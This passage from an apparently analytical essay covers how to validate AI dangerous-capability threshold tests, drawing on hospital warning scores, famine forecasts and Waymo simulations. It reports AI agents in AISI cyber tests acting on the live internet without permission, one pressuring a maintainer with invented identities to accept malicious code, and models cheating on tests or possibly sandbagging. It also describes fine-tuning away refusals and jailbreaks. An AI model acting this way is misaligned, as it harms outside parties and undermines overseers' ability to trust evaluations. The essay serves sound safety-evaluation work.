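All four answers are legitimate, but to different questions. The hypothetical risk is a range because the researchers estimated it in four ways. They also cite a review of 16 published models that predict how long dialysis patients will survive. Five were published without an explanation of how they handled transplants, so nobody can interpret their risk figures.

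The choice matters even more for threshold tests, because the safeguards usually begin on the day of release. Counting from that day, every flagged model has a composite risk of 100 percent, which makes every positive result correct by definition. Its while-untreated risk is zero, which makes every positive result a false alarm. A composite is more informative when treatment is a sign that harm was close. For example, an urgent operation on a blocked artery may stand in for a heart attack. The while-untreated risk could be useful for the weeks between a positive result and the safeguards, when employees may already be using the model. Ignoring treatment gives the protected risk, P(Y(1) = 1), and only the hypothetical strategy gives the unprotected risk.

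Van Geloven and colleagues conclude that only the hypothetical risk can inform the decision to treat, because the others assume that doctors will keep treating patients as they did before. For example, an algorithm meant to find low-risk pneumonia patients whom doctors could treat at home rated those with asthma as low-risk. Patients with asthma had probably done well because hospitals gave them intensive care, so sending them home could have killed some. An AI developer could likewise underestimate risk if it forecast from releases that had safeguards.

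The hypothetical risk is also the hardest to estimate, because few flagged models are unprotected and people may behave differently when there are no safeguards. Van Geloven and colleagues note that the estimate fails if patients change their behaviour once they know that no treatment is available. Similarly, attackers might try a model more often if they knew it had no safeguards, so counting the attempts on a protected model could understate the risk it would pose without protection.

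### Forecasts with a condition attached

Forecasters can state a hypothetical risk by attaching a condition, such as "if released without safeguards". The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends forecasting a disaster twice, once assuming nobody responds to the warning and once assuming people do. A developer could forecast a 60 percent chance of harm without safeguards and 6 percent with them. Adding the safeguards and seeing no harm would not make the 60 percent forecast wrong. The post argues that paired forecasts also show decision-makers how much difference they can make. It suggests that some disagreements about AI risk persist because people assume different responses from companies and governments without saying so.

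A reader commenting on the post objects that a forecast can usually be accurate even when it affects the outcome, as Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon argued. But a developer can't learn from such a forecast whether the response was necessary.

The harm claim concerns the same flagged model with the same evidence, released without safeguards whatever the developer would have preferred, and the question put to forecasters should say so. Suppose a forecaster thinks the model has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous, and expects the developer to drop the safeguards only if further tests clear it. Asked for the risk "if the developer releases it without safeguards", the forecaster could reasonably answer "almost zero", because that release would suggest the tests had cleared the model.

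A conditional forecast cannot be scored if its condition never comes true. If developers add safeguards to every flagged model, a forecaster could put the chance of harm without safeguards at 100 percent for all of them and never be proved wrong. The condition makes the claim about harm precise, but testing that claim requires evidence other than observed outcomes.

### What Anthropic claimed about Claude Opus 4

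In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter standard than the ASL-2 protections on its earlier models. Anthropic said its policy required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for any model it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below that threshold. Opus 4 was in the second group. The company wrote that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold, and that "we cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks". Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, gave the same account in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

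Anthropic divides its evaluations into rule-out tests, meant to show that a model is below a threshold, and rule-in tests, meant to show that it has crossed one. Most are rule-out tests, because the others are harder to run and usually need trials with people. The results for Opus 4 were mixed. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50 percent ruled the capability out, a score above 80 percent ruled it in, and a score in between required more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one and 72 percent on the other. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. In a trial of weapons planning, its uplift was 2.53 times, below the 2.8 limit that Anthropic considered acceptable but too close to rule the capability out.

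If better tests showed that Opus 4 could not give novices significant help, they would refute the claim that "the model has crossed the threshold" but not the claim that "we cannot rule it out," which is about the evidence Anthropic had in May 2025. To refute the second claim, a critic would need to show that the evidence available at the time already placed Opus 4 clearly below the threshold.

Anthropic's caution over this result was reasonable, even though the measured uplift of 2.53 was below 2.8. The trial had only 8 to 10 people in each group, and the control group's average score was 25 percent, give or take 13 points. If the control group's true average had been 20 percent, the uplift would have been about 3.2. The claim that a capability can't be ruled out has a broader weakness, which is that poor testing also makes it true. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs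 actually measure the risk*, question how Anthropic reached its conclusion.

A long series of such claims would be easier to check, provided the developer said what probability it meant by "cannot rule out". Suppose it meant at least a 10 percent chance that the model has the capability, and that the cases are independent. Later tests that found the capability in none of six such models would prove little, because that would happen up to 53 percent of the time even if the developer's judgement were sound. Finding it in none of 50 would happen at most about 0.5 percent of the time, and would show that the developer was too cautious. Anthropic gave no such figure for Opus 4.

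Anthropic's negative findings that day were easier to refute. It ruled out the need for ASL-3 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, although that model's virology scores, 55 and 63.5 percent, were also in the middle zone. One convincing demonstration that Sonnet 4 could significantly help a novice make a weapon would prove this judgement wrong. Anthropic also ruled out ASL-4, the next level up, for Opus 4.

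For evidence on the harm claim, Anthropic also asked biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Deloitte whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harmful use. They saw substantially more risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Without ASL-3, the model would have been released under ASL-2, which includes training it to refuse dangerous requests. Participants in the planning trial, however, used a version with its safeguards removed. The trial therefore shows what the model could do, but an attacker using an ASL-2 release would first have had to get past its refusals.

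The decision claim had other grounds. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to apply the protections to its next model even if it had not yet established that they were needed. It wanted to be ready before they became necessary, and to start improving them. The protections had drawbacks, including moderate extra computing and the blocking of some legitimate requests. But the benefits of acting early could have justified them even if Opus 4 lacked the capability, particularly as Anthropic judged in 2026 that a later model could significantly help people with similar backgrounds. If the company would have added the protections whatever the tests showed, however, an evaluator should not credit the tests for any harm the protections prevented.

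Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. In September 2025 it still described them as precautionary. Each version of the claim requires different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that could test it | Evidence that cannot settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the capability | Harder tests of a safeguards-off model, with better elicitation; trials that compare people with and without the model | A lack of harm after release |
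| The developer cannot rule the capability out | An independent review of the evidence available at the time; over many such claims, the share of models that later prove to have the capability | A later finding that one model lacks the capability |
| The model would cause harm without the triggered safeguards | Outcomes of comparable unprotected releases; evidence of what attackers tried and what stopped them | A high capability score; a lack of harm with the safeguards on |
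| Acting on the result does more good than not acting | Estimates of harm and cost with and without the safeguards, including what the developer would have done without the test | Proof that the model has the capability |

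## Counting harm that was prevented

An evaluator can choose an outcome that still shows up when the harm has been prevented, rather than counting only the harm that occurs. Hospitals count emergency treatment as well as deaths. Famine analysts estimate how many people would go hungry without food aid. Waymo, a driverless-car company, simulates the collisions its safety drivers may have prevented. An evaluator using these measures can also wrongly credit a warning with preventing harm that would never have happened. None of the studies concerns threshold tests, so applying their methods to AI is an inference.

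### Rescues as well as deaths

Hospital early warning scores combine routine measurements, such as heart rate and breathing rate, to flag patients who are getting worse. Deaths are a poor check on these scores, especially in children's wards, where few patients die. *Paediatric early warning systems* (Roland, Powell and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that compared 10 hospitals using a warning score with 11 that had none. The trial covered about 150,000 children and found no effect on mortality. But there were fewer than two deaths per 1,000 discharges, and in about half of those deaths doctors had already agreed not to attempt resuscitation. Roland and colleagues conclude that mortality is not a robust main outcome for such trials.

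Researchers therefore use composite outcomes, which count a patient if any one of several events occurs. One of the best known for children is critical deterioration, which counts a child who moves from a ward to intensive care and needs a ventilator, or drugs to support the heart and circulation, within 12 hours (Liang, Carey and colleagues, 2023, *Association between mortality and critical events within 48 hours of transfer*). In the study that introduced the measure, these events were about eight times as common as cardiac or respiratory arrests (1.52 against 0.18 per 1,000 patient-days). Of the children who had critical deterioration, 16.7 percent died, compared with 1.3 percent of the others. The events were therefore common enough to study and closely linked to death.

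Liang and colleagues examined 10,741 transfers to intensive care at two American hospitals and found that 38 percent of the first critical events within 48 hours came after the 12-hour limit. These later events were associated with a higher risk of death. A longer window counts more of these events, but it also includes children who got worse for reasons nobody on the ward could have noticed. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend the 48-hour measure only where the warning system could have influenced the events.

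Gonem, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration*, chose a milder outcome, closer to the purpose of a warning. They defined clinically significant deterioration as a specific event that required a change in treatment. Hospital databases don't record this directly, so two doctors read the notes of 1,100 stays on respiratory wards, using a standard list of events and treatments. One doctor first tried the list on 50 cases, and the two reviewed ten cases together to agree on an approach. They found 347 events in the 271 stays set aside for validation. At its usual cut-off for an urgent response, the standard British early warning score had 88 percent sensitivity and 54 percent specificity for deterioration within four hours.

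This method takes a lot of work, and the choice of cases can bias the results. To find enough events, Gonem and colleagues mostly selected stays in which the patient died, went to intensive care or reached a very high warning score. They accept that this distorts the predictive values but argue that sensitivity and specificity remain valid. That is doubtful for sensitivity, because the selection leaves out most patients who deteriorated without a very high score and recovered on the ward, whom the score was more likely to miss. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it looked for misuse only in the conversations its classifier rated most dangerous.

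### When the alert causes the rescue

Composite outcomes have a more basic problem if the alert can cause one of the events they count. Suppose an alert flags 100 of 1,000 patients at random. Among both flagged and unflagged patients, 5 percent will die or go to intensive care regardless of the alert. Staff move 40 of the flagged patients to intensive care as a precaution, without regard to their condition. About three of the other 60 die or go to intensive care anyway. If the outcome is "death or transfer to intensive care", 43 percent of flagged patients have it, compared with 5 percent of the others. An alert with no predictive value therefore appears to identify patients at more than eight times the normal risk.

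Doctors' habits can have a similar effect even without an alert. Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues (2022), in *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, used the records of 22,251 Dutch patients in hospital with Covid-19 to predict a combined outcome of death or admission to intensive care within 28 days. For a 75-year-old man with two other medical conditions, the estimated risk was 46 percent. Three other ways of handling intensive care gave a risk of death between 33 and 40 percent. The combined prediction partly reflected whom doctors would admit to intensive care. It ranked patients under 70 as higher-risk than the other methods did, because younger patients often went to intensive care but seldom died.

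A narrower definition of rescue reduces this problem. Critical deterioration counts only children who were put on a ventilator or given powerful drugs, and doctors do not do either to a healthy child just because an alarm went off. Under a measure like this, the precautionary transfers caused by the random alert would no longer count, and the flagged patients would look no sicker than the rest.

But a narrow definition also misses the most successful rescues. If a nurse notices the danger early and simple treatment keeps the child off a ventilator, there is no critical deterioration to count, and the warning looks like a false alarm. Roland and colleagues similarly suggest that the focus on deaths may have hidden the benefit of safety measures that work early enough to avoid intensive care. In the hospitals Liang and colleagues studied, 87 percent of children transferred to intensive care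 had no critical event there. Some of these transfers may have been unnecessary and others just in time, but the outcome measure cannot separate the two. *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children* leaves such transfers out of the analysis, so a successful early rescue counts neither for nor against the score.

*Validity and effectiveness of paediatric early warning systems* (Trubey, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 36 validation studies and found that the positive predictive value of children's warning tools was consistently low. Successful early treatment may explain some of the apparent false alarms, but nobody can tell from the totals how many.

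Counting prevented harm requires reviewing individual cases. *Accuracy and Monitoring of Pediatric Early Warning Score (PEWS) Scores* used each child's notes and orders to confirm that deterioration, rather than a planned procedure, had led to the transfer. A reviewer who does not know whether the alert went off could also judge whether the child needed the rescue. The equivalent for a threshold test is judging whether the safeguards stopped someone the model would otherwise have helped.

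### Need without help

Famine analysts count prevented hunger in their forecasts. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government funds, uses a five-phase scale that runs from Minimal to Famine, with Crisis as the third phase. Its "population in need" is everyone who is in Crisis or worse, or who probably would be without food aid. FEWS NET's *Food Assistance Outlook Brief* (2026) projects that 120 to 130 million people in the countries it covers will be in need in November 2026. That figure leaves out the effect of aid, but the brief also gives the worst phase FEWS NET expects in each country after allowing for planned and likely aid.

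Suppose analysts project that 40,000 people in a district will be in need, and donors send food. When the time comes, 15,000 people are in Crisis or worse, and the analysts estimate that the aid kept another 20,000 from being so. The estimated need without aid was therefore 35,000, and the projection was 5,000 too high. An evaluator who counted only the people in Crisis or worse would put the error at 25,000, because they would wrongly include the 20,000 people the aid protected.

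The correction depends on the figure of 20,000, which nobody can observe. If the organisation that made the forecast also estimates the effect of the aid, it can make its own forecast look right. The IPC, the international partnership behind the five-phase scale, also defines and estimates need differently from FEWS NET, so an evaluator can't check FEWS NET's figures against the IPC's without adjusting for the difference.

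Researchers have mostly compared the food insecurity phase FEWS NET projected for an area with the phase it later assigned, which is easier than estimating how much harm the warnings prevented. Backer and Billing (2021), in *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa*, did this for 25 countries from 2009 to 2020 and found that 84 percent of projections were accurate. Accuracy dropped sharply as food insecurity became more severe, and wrong projections were more often too pessimistic than too optimistic. This pattern would be expected if warnings bring aid and the aid works. Backer and Billing report that it appears connected to differences in humanitarian response, but also to climate and conflict.

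Later evaluations were less favourable. In *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network*, Bertetti, Agnolucci and colleagues (2024) compared near-term projections with the next assessment in 24 African countries and Yemen, and found that the projections were 78 percent accurate. Repeating the previous assessment would have been right about 76 percent of the time, because conditions in most places change little between reports. Accuracy was around 92 percent in Uganda and Cameroon but only 57 percent in Somalia and 60 percent in South Sudan. A threshold test can similarly achieve high overall accuracy with ease while dangerous models are rare, since a test that cleared every model would usually be right.

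Some of the overestimates had nothing to do with aid. Bertetti and colleagues found the largest drop in accuracy in projections from the summer of 2020, when FEWS NET overestimated the immediate effect of Covid-19. It projected emergencies in parts of Yemen and Sudan, but they did not occur.

*Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* (Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues, 2026) compared FEWS NET's projections for Somalia from 2017 to 2025 with later assessments. The projections matched the assessments in 61.8 percent of cases, were too pessimistic in 26.6 percent and were too optimistic in 11.6 percent. When FEWS NET projected an Emergency, the fourth phase, a milder assessment followed more often than a matching one. Projections could look too pessimistic if they triggered aid that prevented the hunger they predicted. Seyffer and colleagues thought a large effect of this kind unlikely,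 because few aid programmes in Somalia were yet acting on forecasts in this way. They interpreted the pessimism as caution, which makes sense if missing a famine is worse than sending food too early.

Their argument covers aid sent early because of a forecast, but ordinary food aid could also have improved conditions before the next assessment. To test this, an evaluator could add the estimated effect of aid back in, as in the district example, and see whether the overestimates shrink most where the most food arrived. If they remained just as large in places that received little aid, prevented hunger would not explain them. The evaluator would also need independent data. Seyffer and colleagues acknowledge that comparing an organisation's projections with its own later assessments measures consistency, because both may rest on the same sources and assumptions.

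For AI, the closest equivalent to the population in need is the number of would-be attackers a model would materially help without the triggered safeguards, including those the safeguards stop.

### Replaying the moments before a rescue

Waymo estimates prevented harm one event at a time. During its tests around Phoenix, Arizona, a trained operator behind the wheel could take over from the automated system. A takeover could prevent a collision and so hide a fault in the software. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company simulated what would have happened if the operator had not intervened.

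The simulation starts from the car's recorded position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. Waymo feeds the recorded sensor data into the software, calculates the path the car would have taken, and checks whether it crosses anyone else's recorded path. Where paths cross, a collision might still have been avoided, because a driver behind a slowing car would normally brake too. In these cases, Waymo replaces the other person's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a crash. If the simulation still ends in contact, Waymo estimates the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

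Waymo used the software version running in the car at the time. A newer version might have done better, but partly because engineers had used these same takeovers to improve it. An AI developer that replays a conversation should likewise use the version of the model the person was talking to.

Schwall and colleagues counted 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts over 6.1 million miles, almost all of them driven with an operator on board. Two of the simulated contacts had also happened in reality, but less severely because the operator had taken over, so Waymo counted the simulated versions. Eight of the 47 events were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and five of these were simulated, so counting only actual collisions would have missed most of the serious events.

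In the simulation, no contact followed more than 99.9 percent of takeovers. This figure is weak evidence about the operators' judgement, because they take over for many reasons and only a tiny fraction of takeovers concern safety. Counting every takeover as a collision warning would make almost all of them false alarms. An evaluator has to decide which events count as warnings before calculating how many were right.

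The result also depends on how the simulation models other people's reactions. Schwall and colleagues call their simulations "informative, but not definitive". Real drivers differ in how fast they react, but the models behind the published figures give only one response to each situation. In one case, a car was coming towards the Waymo vehicle in the wrong lane late at night. Waymo assumed the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve, so it recorded a head-on collision. A more alert simulated driver might have avoided it. Running each case many times with different reactions would give a probability of collision instead of a yes or no. Outsiders would also find the results easier to trust if Waymo did not own the models of human behaviour.

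An AI developer could replay a blocked conversation by letting the model answer in a contained environment. If the developer trains all its models to refuse dangerous requests, the replay should keep that training and remove only the safeguards that the positive result triggered. Otherwise the developer would credit the classifiers with stopping requests the model would have refused anyway.

The model's first answer is easy to reproduce, but the person's next question is harder to predict because it depends on how they would have reacted to that answer. Waymo has to predict other people's behaviour for a few seconds, while an attempt to make a biological weapon could take months of work that no log records. A replay can therefore show what help the person would have received, but not whether an attack would have followed. It can show more in computer security, where the developer can run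 the model's code against a copy of the target to see whether the attack works.

### Reviewing blocked attempts

A developer blocks more conversations than its experts can replay, so it has to work from a sample. The figures in the following example are invented. Classifiers block 200,000 conversations about biology in six months. An automated ranking places 2,000 of them in a high-concern group and the other 198,000 in a low-concern group. Experts replay a random sample from each group.

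A case counts as material assistance averted only if it meets three conditions. The person was seeking help with an attack of the kind described in the threat model, the AI model would have given correct help with a step where attackers commonly fail, and the person could not easily have gotten equally good help elsewhere. The ranges in the table use 95 percent confidence limits.

| Group | Blocked conversations | Reviewed | Cases in the sample | Estimated cases in the group | Plausible range |
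|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High concern | 2,000 | 400 | 10 | 50 | 25 to 90 |
| Low concern | 198,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 590 |

The best estimate is 50 cases, but most of the uncertainty comes from the low-concern group, in which the experts found no cases. A sample of 1,000 could contain no cases even if the true rate were 0.3 percent, so the group's 198,000 conversations could include nearly 600 cases. To bring that upper limit down to 50, the experts would have to review about 12,000 low-concern conversations and still find no cases. A developer that reviewed only the high-concern group would get a much more precise figure, but only by assuming that its ranking missed no cases.

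The same method can help estimate how effective the safeguards are. Suppose experts also sample the conversations that the classifiers let through, and estimate that the model gave material assistance in five. The safeguards then stopped 50 of 55 cases, or 91 percent. This probably overstates the share of harm prevented, because people who get past a classifier are likely to be more skilled than those it stops. The percentage is also difficult to measure, since a popular model has far more permitted conversations than blocked ones.

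Reviewers should not know which conversations the classifiers blocked or whether the model had tested positive. If they know that the developer considers a model dangerous, they may read bad intentions into an ambiguous question. The developer can remove the block notices and mix in permitted conversations and conversations with models that its tests cleared. One group of reviewers could judge what the person wanted and another how useful the answer would have been, so that an alarming request does not make a poor answer seem more useful than it is.

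A developer cannot establish that a conversation was dangerous from its classifier's label alone. In a medical example, *Delta MEWS combined with SpO2 for identifying MEWS-based high-alert status* used the change in a warning score to predict whether patients would reach a high level on the same score, and acknowledged an "inherent circularity". The developer would make the same mistake if it treated every conversation its classifier labeled dangerous as averted misuse, because it would be checking the classifier against its own labels.

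At least two experts should judge each conversation independently, and the developer should report how often they agree. Percent agreement can mislead when positive cases are rare. Suppose two reviewers each find ten cases among the 400 high-concern conversations, but only five are the same. They agree on 390 of the 400, or 97.5 percent, mostly because both rejected nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is only about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The estimate for the whole group is 25 if both reviewers must accept a case and 75 if one is enough, so the developer should decide in advance how to resolve disagreements. It could also follow Gonem and colleagues by giving reviewers a standard list and testing it on a few cases first.

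Even a perfect review of conversations covers only the people who tried to misuse the model. It misses those who were deterred by the safeguards, failed the identity checks for restricted access, or chose a rival's model. A model with well-known protections could have almost no blocked attempts because the protections deter people so well. The review also misses harm prevented by tighter security, since a thief who gives up on stealing the weights leaves no conversation.

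Other errors inflate the count. One person may try the same request 30 times in different words, so the developer should count people as well as conversations. Some of the most determined attempts will come from paid testers rather than attackers. If a blocked user rephrases the request and gets the answer an hour later, the block prevented nothing, and reviewers need to check the account's later conversations to notice this.

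Many attackers would fail even with a model's help, as Deloitte's specialists concluded about Claude Opus 4. If the 50 conversations came from 20 people, and the model's help would have raised each person's chance of a successful attack by one percentage point, the safeguards prevented 0.2 attacks on average. If the increase would have been only 0.01 points, they prevented 0.002. Experts can judge an answer's usefulness much better than they can judge these probabilities, so it makes sense to report material assistance as the main outcome and any estimate of prevented attacks separately.

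Raw numbers of blocked conversations are much less informative. For example, the fall in biology blocks with Claude Mythos 5.2 does not show whether the classifiers stopped fewer attackers or obstructed fewer biologists. A case study of a banned account can show that someone tried to misuse a model, but not how common such attempts are. Outsiders could check a developer's estimate if the developer published the number of blocked conversations and accounts, how it drew the sample, the instructions it gave reviewers, how often reviewers agreed, and the results for each group. It could do this without revealing dangerous details.

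### Could such a warning ever be wrong?

An obvious objection to counting prevented harm is that no result could then count against the test. The developer could say that the warning was right if harm occurs, and that the safeguards worked if it doesn't. It could defend any number of needless restrictions this way.

The objection is sound if the developer treats a lack of harm as evidence of success. To avoid this, the developer can decide in advance what evidence would put a positive result into each of four categories, and leave a result unresolved if nothing happens and nobody finds out why. The criteria below are one possible set, to be applied in the order shown two years after release. A serious attempt is one in which reviewers agree that the person was seeking help with an attack covered by the threat model.

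| Category | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | Investigators trace harm of the kind the test warned about to help from the flagged model |
| Averted | Blinded reviewers find at least five people whom the model would have materially helped without the triggered safeguards |
| False | Harder tests show that the model could not have given material help, or reviewers replay serious attempts by at least 60 people and find that it would have helped none of them |
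| Unresolved | The evidence meets none of these criteria, for example because reviewers found too few serious attempts |

The number 60 guards against concluding too soon that the model would not have helped such people. If it would have helped 5 percent of them, the chance of finding none among 60 would be less than 5 percent. A developer could choose other numbers, but before the release it should publish them or file them with an outside body, along with the names of those who will decide. "Averted" slightly overstates the result, because a case counted this way shows that the safeguards withheld material help, not that they stopped an attack.

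Suppose a developer has had ten positive results and classifies one as confirmed, three as averted, two as false and four as unresolved. Counting only actual harm gives a positive predictive value of 10 percent. Including the averted cases raises it to at least 40 percent, and to 80 percent if all the unresolved warnings were correct, so the value is best reported as a range of 40 to 80 percent. Dropping the unresolved cases would give a single figure of 67 percent, but this assumes that they resemble the others. They may not, because safeguards that deter people from attempting harm leave little evidence for reviewers to find.

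Reviewers might still count almost any attempt as averted. The developer can check this by replaying the same conversations with an older model that it has cleared, without telling the reviewers which model wrote which answer. If they find material help just as often in the older model's answers, either the criteria are too loose or the developer was wrong to clear that model. Either way, the averted attempts don't show that the test distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones.

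The developer also has to search for misuse of the models it cleared, using the same criteria and effort as for the models it flagged. It doesn't need to replay conversations with the cleared models, because they answered without the extra safeguards and reviewers can read the answers people received. If the developer examines only flagged models, it will find prevented harm only where its test predicted danger, and it won't discover the dangerous models the test missed.

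## Checking the test against the capability itself

Blocked attempts are weak evidence about a dangerous model if few people tried to misuse it. But evaluators can check whether a model has the capability a test indicates without relying on attackers. They can remove the safeguards in a contained setting, test the model harder than the developer did, and compare their results with the developer's. Removing the safeguards sets e, their effectiveness, to zero, so they no longer distort the test's apparent accuracy. This comparison can check only the capability claim, not the harm claim.

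### Testing with the safeguards off

A safeguards-off model is a version without refusal training or blocking classifiers, which evaluators test in containment. A developer can switch off the classifiers, but refusal training is harder to undo. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time. In that case, no earlier version without refusals exists, and the developer has to remove the refusals through further training.

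Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI did this with five of Meta's Llama 3 models, whose weights anyone can download. They trained each model on a small dataset containing 55 harmful requests with detailed answers. In the Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters, refusals of dangerous chemistry requests fell from 46 to 8 percent, while its score on multiple-choice chemistry questions stayed at 64 percent. The other four models' scores moved by at most two percentage points.

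Before trusting a safeguards-off model, an evaluator should check that it rarely refuses and is as capable as the original. Llama 3.3, which also has 70 billion parameters, still refused 21 percent of the dangerous requests after the extra training. Anyone who mistook those refusals for inability would underestimate the model. Accuracy on the open-ended requests rose in only one of the five models, although fewer refusals should have led to more correct answers. Bowen and colleagues doubt that their automated grading of these answers captured the models' ability as well as the multiple-choice questions did.

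Models tested without safeguards need containment because they can do damage during the test. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models. In August 2026, AISI reported that in 10 of those runs an AI agent had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet without permission. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its cyber classifiers, took the other two. In the worst incident, an agent tried to slip malicious code into open-source software and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it.

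AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering the design of its evaluations. It had given the agents internet access because attackers have it, so containment may lower the measured capability by removing tools a real attacker would use.

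### Results before and after the safeguards

Bowen and colleagues want developers to publish test results from both before and after they apply safeguards. The first set estimates what an attacker could do with unrestricted access, for instance after stealing the weights or finding a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. The second set measures how well the safeguards hold. Bowen and colleagues draw different conclusions from each combination:

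| | Model refuses dangerous requests | Model complies with them |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before the next model |
| **Dangerous capability found** | May be safe behind restricted access if the weights are secure | Not safe to release without stronger safeguards |

Bowen and colleagues illustrated the argument with four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used a proxy, WMDP-Chem, which is a set of about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that could be useful for weapons. The questions are innocuous enough that the models almost never refused them. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that an automated filter classified as unsafe, and used another automated grader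 to judge whether each model complied.

| Model | Correct on multiple-choice questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous in the first column, and o1 and Gemini look equally safe in the second. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the work, applied limits of 60 percent for knowledge and 20 percent for compliance. GPT-4o exceeded both, while o1 exceeded only the knowledge limit. These limits are arbitrary, and the verdicts depend on them. If 80 percent were an acceptable score for knowledge, all four models might be suitable for release, and GPT-4o's weak refusals would mainly be a warning about its successors.

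The experiment is a proof of concept. Choosing the right answer from a list is much easier than guiding someone through a synthesis, and 39 requests are too few to measure the compliance rate precisely. A model that complied with five of them, or 13 percent, could have a true rate from about 6 to 27 percent, so it could be above or below the 20 percent limit.

Paired results help validate a threshold test because they provide separate evidence about whether the positive result was right and how well the safeguards work, which the record of harm mixes together. But the compliance rate isn't the same as 1 − e, because attackers can rephrase a request. If each version has an independent 13 percent chance of getting through, there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one of five versions will. Bowen and colleagues therefore treat results from tests with the safeguards on as a lower bound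 on the harm an attacker could do.

A developer might object that one set of results is enough to show that a model is safe, since the model either lacks the capability or reliably refuses to use it. Bowen and colleagues reply that evaluations should also help people plan for more capable models and for safeguards failing. A second set of results also matters for validation, because if a developer publishes only the reassuring results from the protected model, outsiders have nothing to compare its positive finding with.

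When Bowen and colleagues surveyed the industry in early 2025, few developers reported results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done so for o1. Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its models without saying how often they refused. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to models with safeguards. That has changed, at least in computer security, where AISI now tests some of the most capable models with their safeguards disabled.

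### Why positives are easier to confirm than negatives

If a model completes a task, it can do the task. If it fails, the tester may have used the wrong prompt or tools, or given up too early. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. Its best example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a type of software flaw, in one benchmark. Other researchers then gave it better scaffolding (the software and tools that help a model work through a task), and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent with several attempts. If the threshold for a positive result had been 50 percent, the result would have changed from negative to positive without any change to the model's weights.

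A positive result needs checking because a model can pass a test without using the capability it is meant to measure. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models looked for shortcuts or took forbidden actions in AISI's cyber tests. The rate ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. An evaluator can read the record of a successful run to see how the model succeeded. Some shortcuts take hacking skill, so the evaluator should judge whether the model's actions demonstrate the capability rather than automatically discard the run.

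No such inspection can settle a negative result. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think a negative result could in principle be convincing if the evaluators are better than the attackers at getting dangerous help out of the model. Evaluators have an advantage when only they can remove the model's safeguards and train it further, but they lose it if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a state with large resources and its own specialists. A negative result is even less conclusive for a model that might act on its own, since it could use abilities that no human managed to elicit, or deliberately do badly on the test.

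### What to compare the test with

Since no test shows everything a model can do, the reference standard only has to be better than the threshold test and independent of it. Trials that compare people with and without the model are one option when the danger comes from a human attacker. Evaluators who test the model alone have four main options. Their order in the table is a judgement that favours standards needing the fewest assumptions to get from the test to the threat.

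| Rank | Reference standard | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A full end-to-end task | Requires every step of the attack, in sequence | Expensive, so evaluators have only a few |
| 2 | Longer and better-funded elicitation on the original tasks | Separates lack of effort from lack of ability | Repeats any flaw in the choice of tasks |
| 3 | A retest months later | Uses prompts and tools that did not exist at the time | May credit the model with help that the first testers could not have given it |
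| 4 | Independent expert judgement | Covers steps that nobody can safely test | Experts may share the developer's assumptions |

Letting a model read and write more text can change a result even when the tasks stay the same. AISI caps most of its narrow cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the capped results understate what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and all six on every attempt without it.

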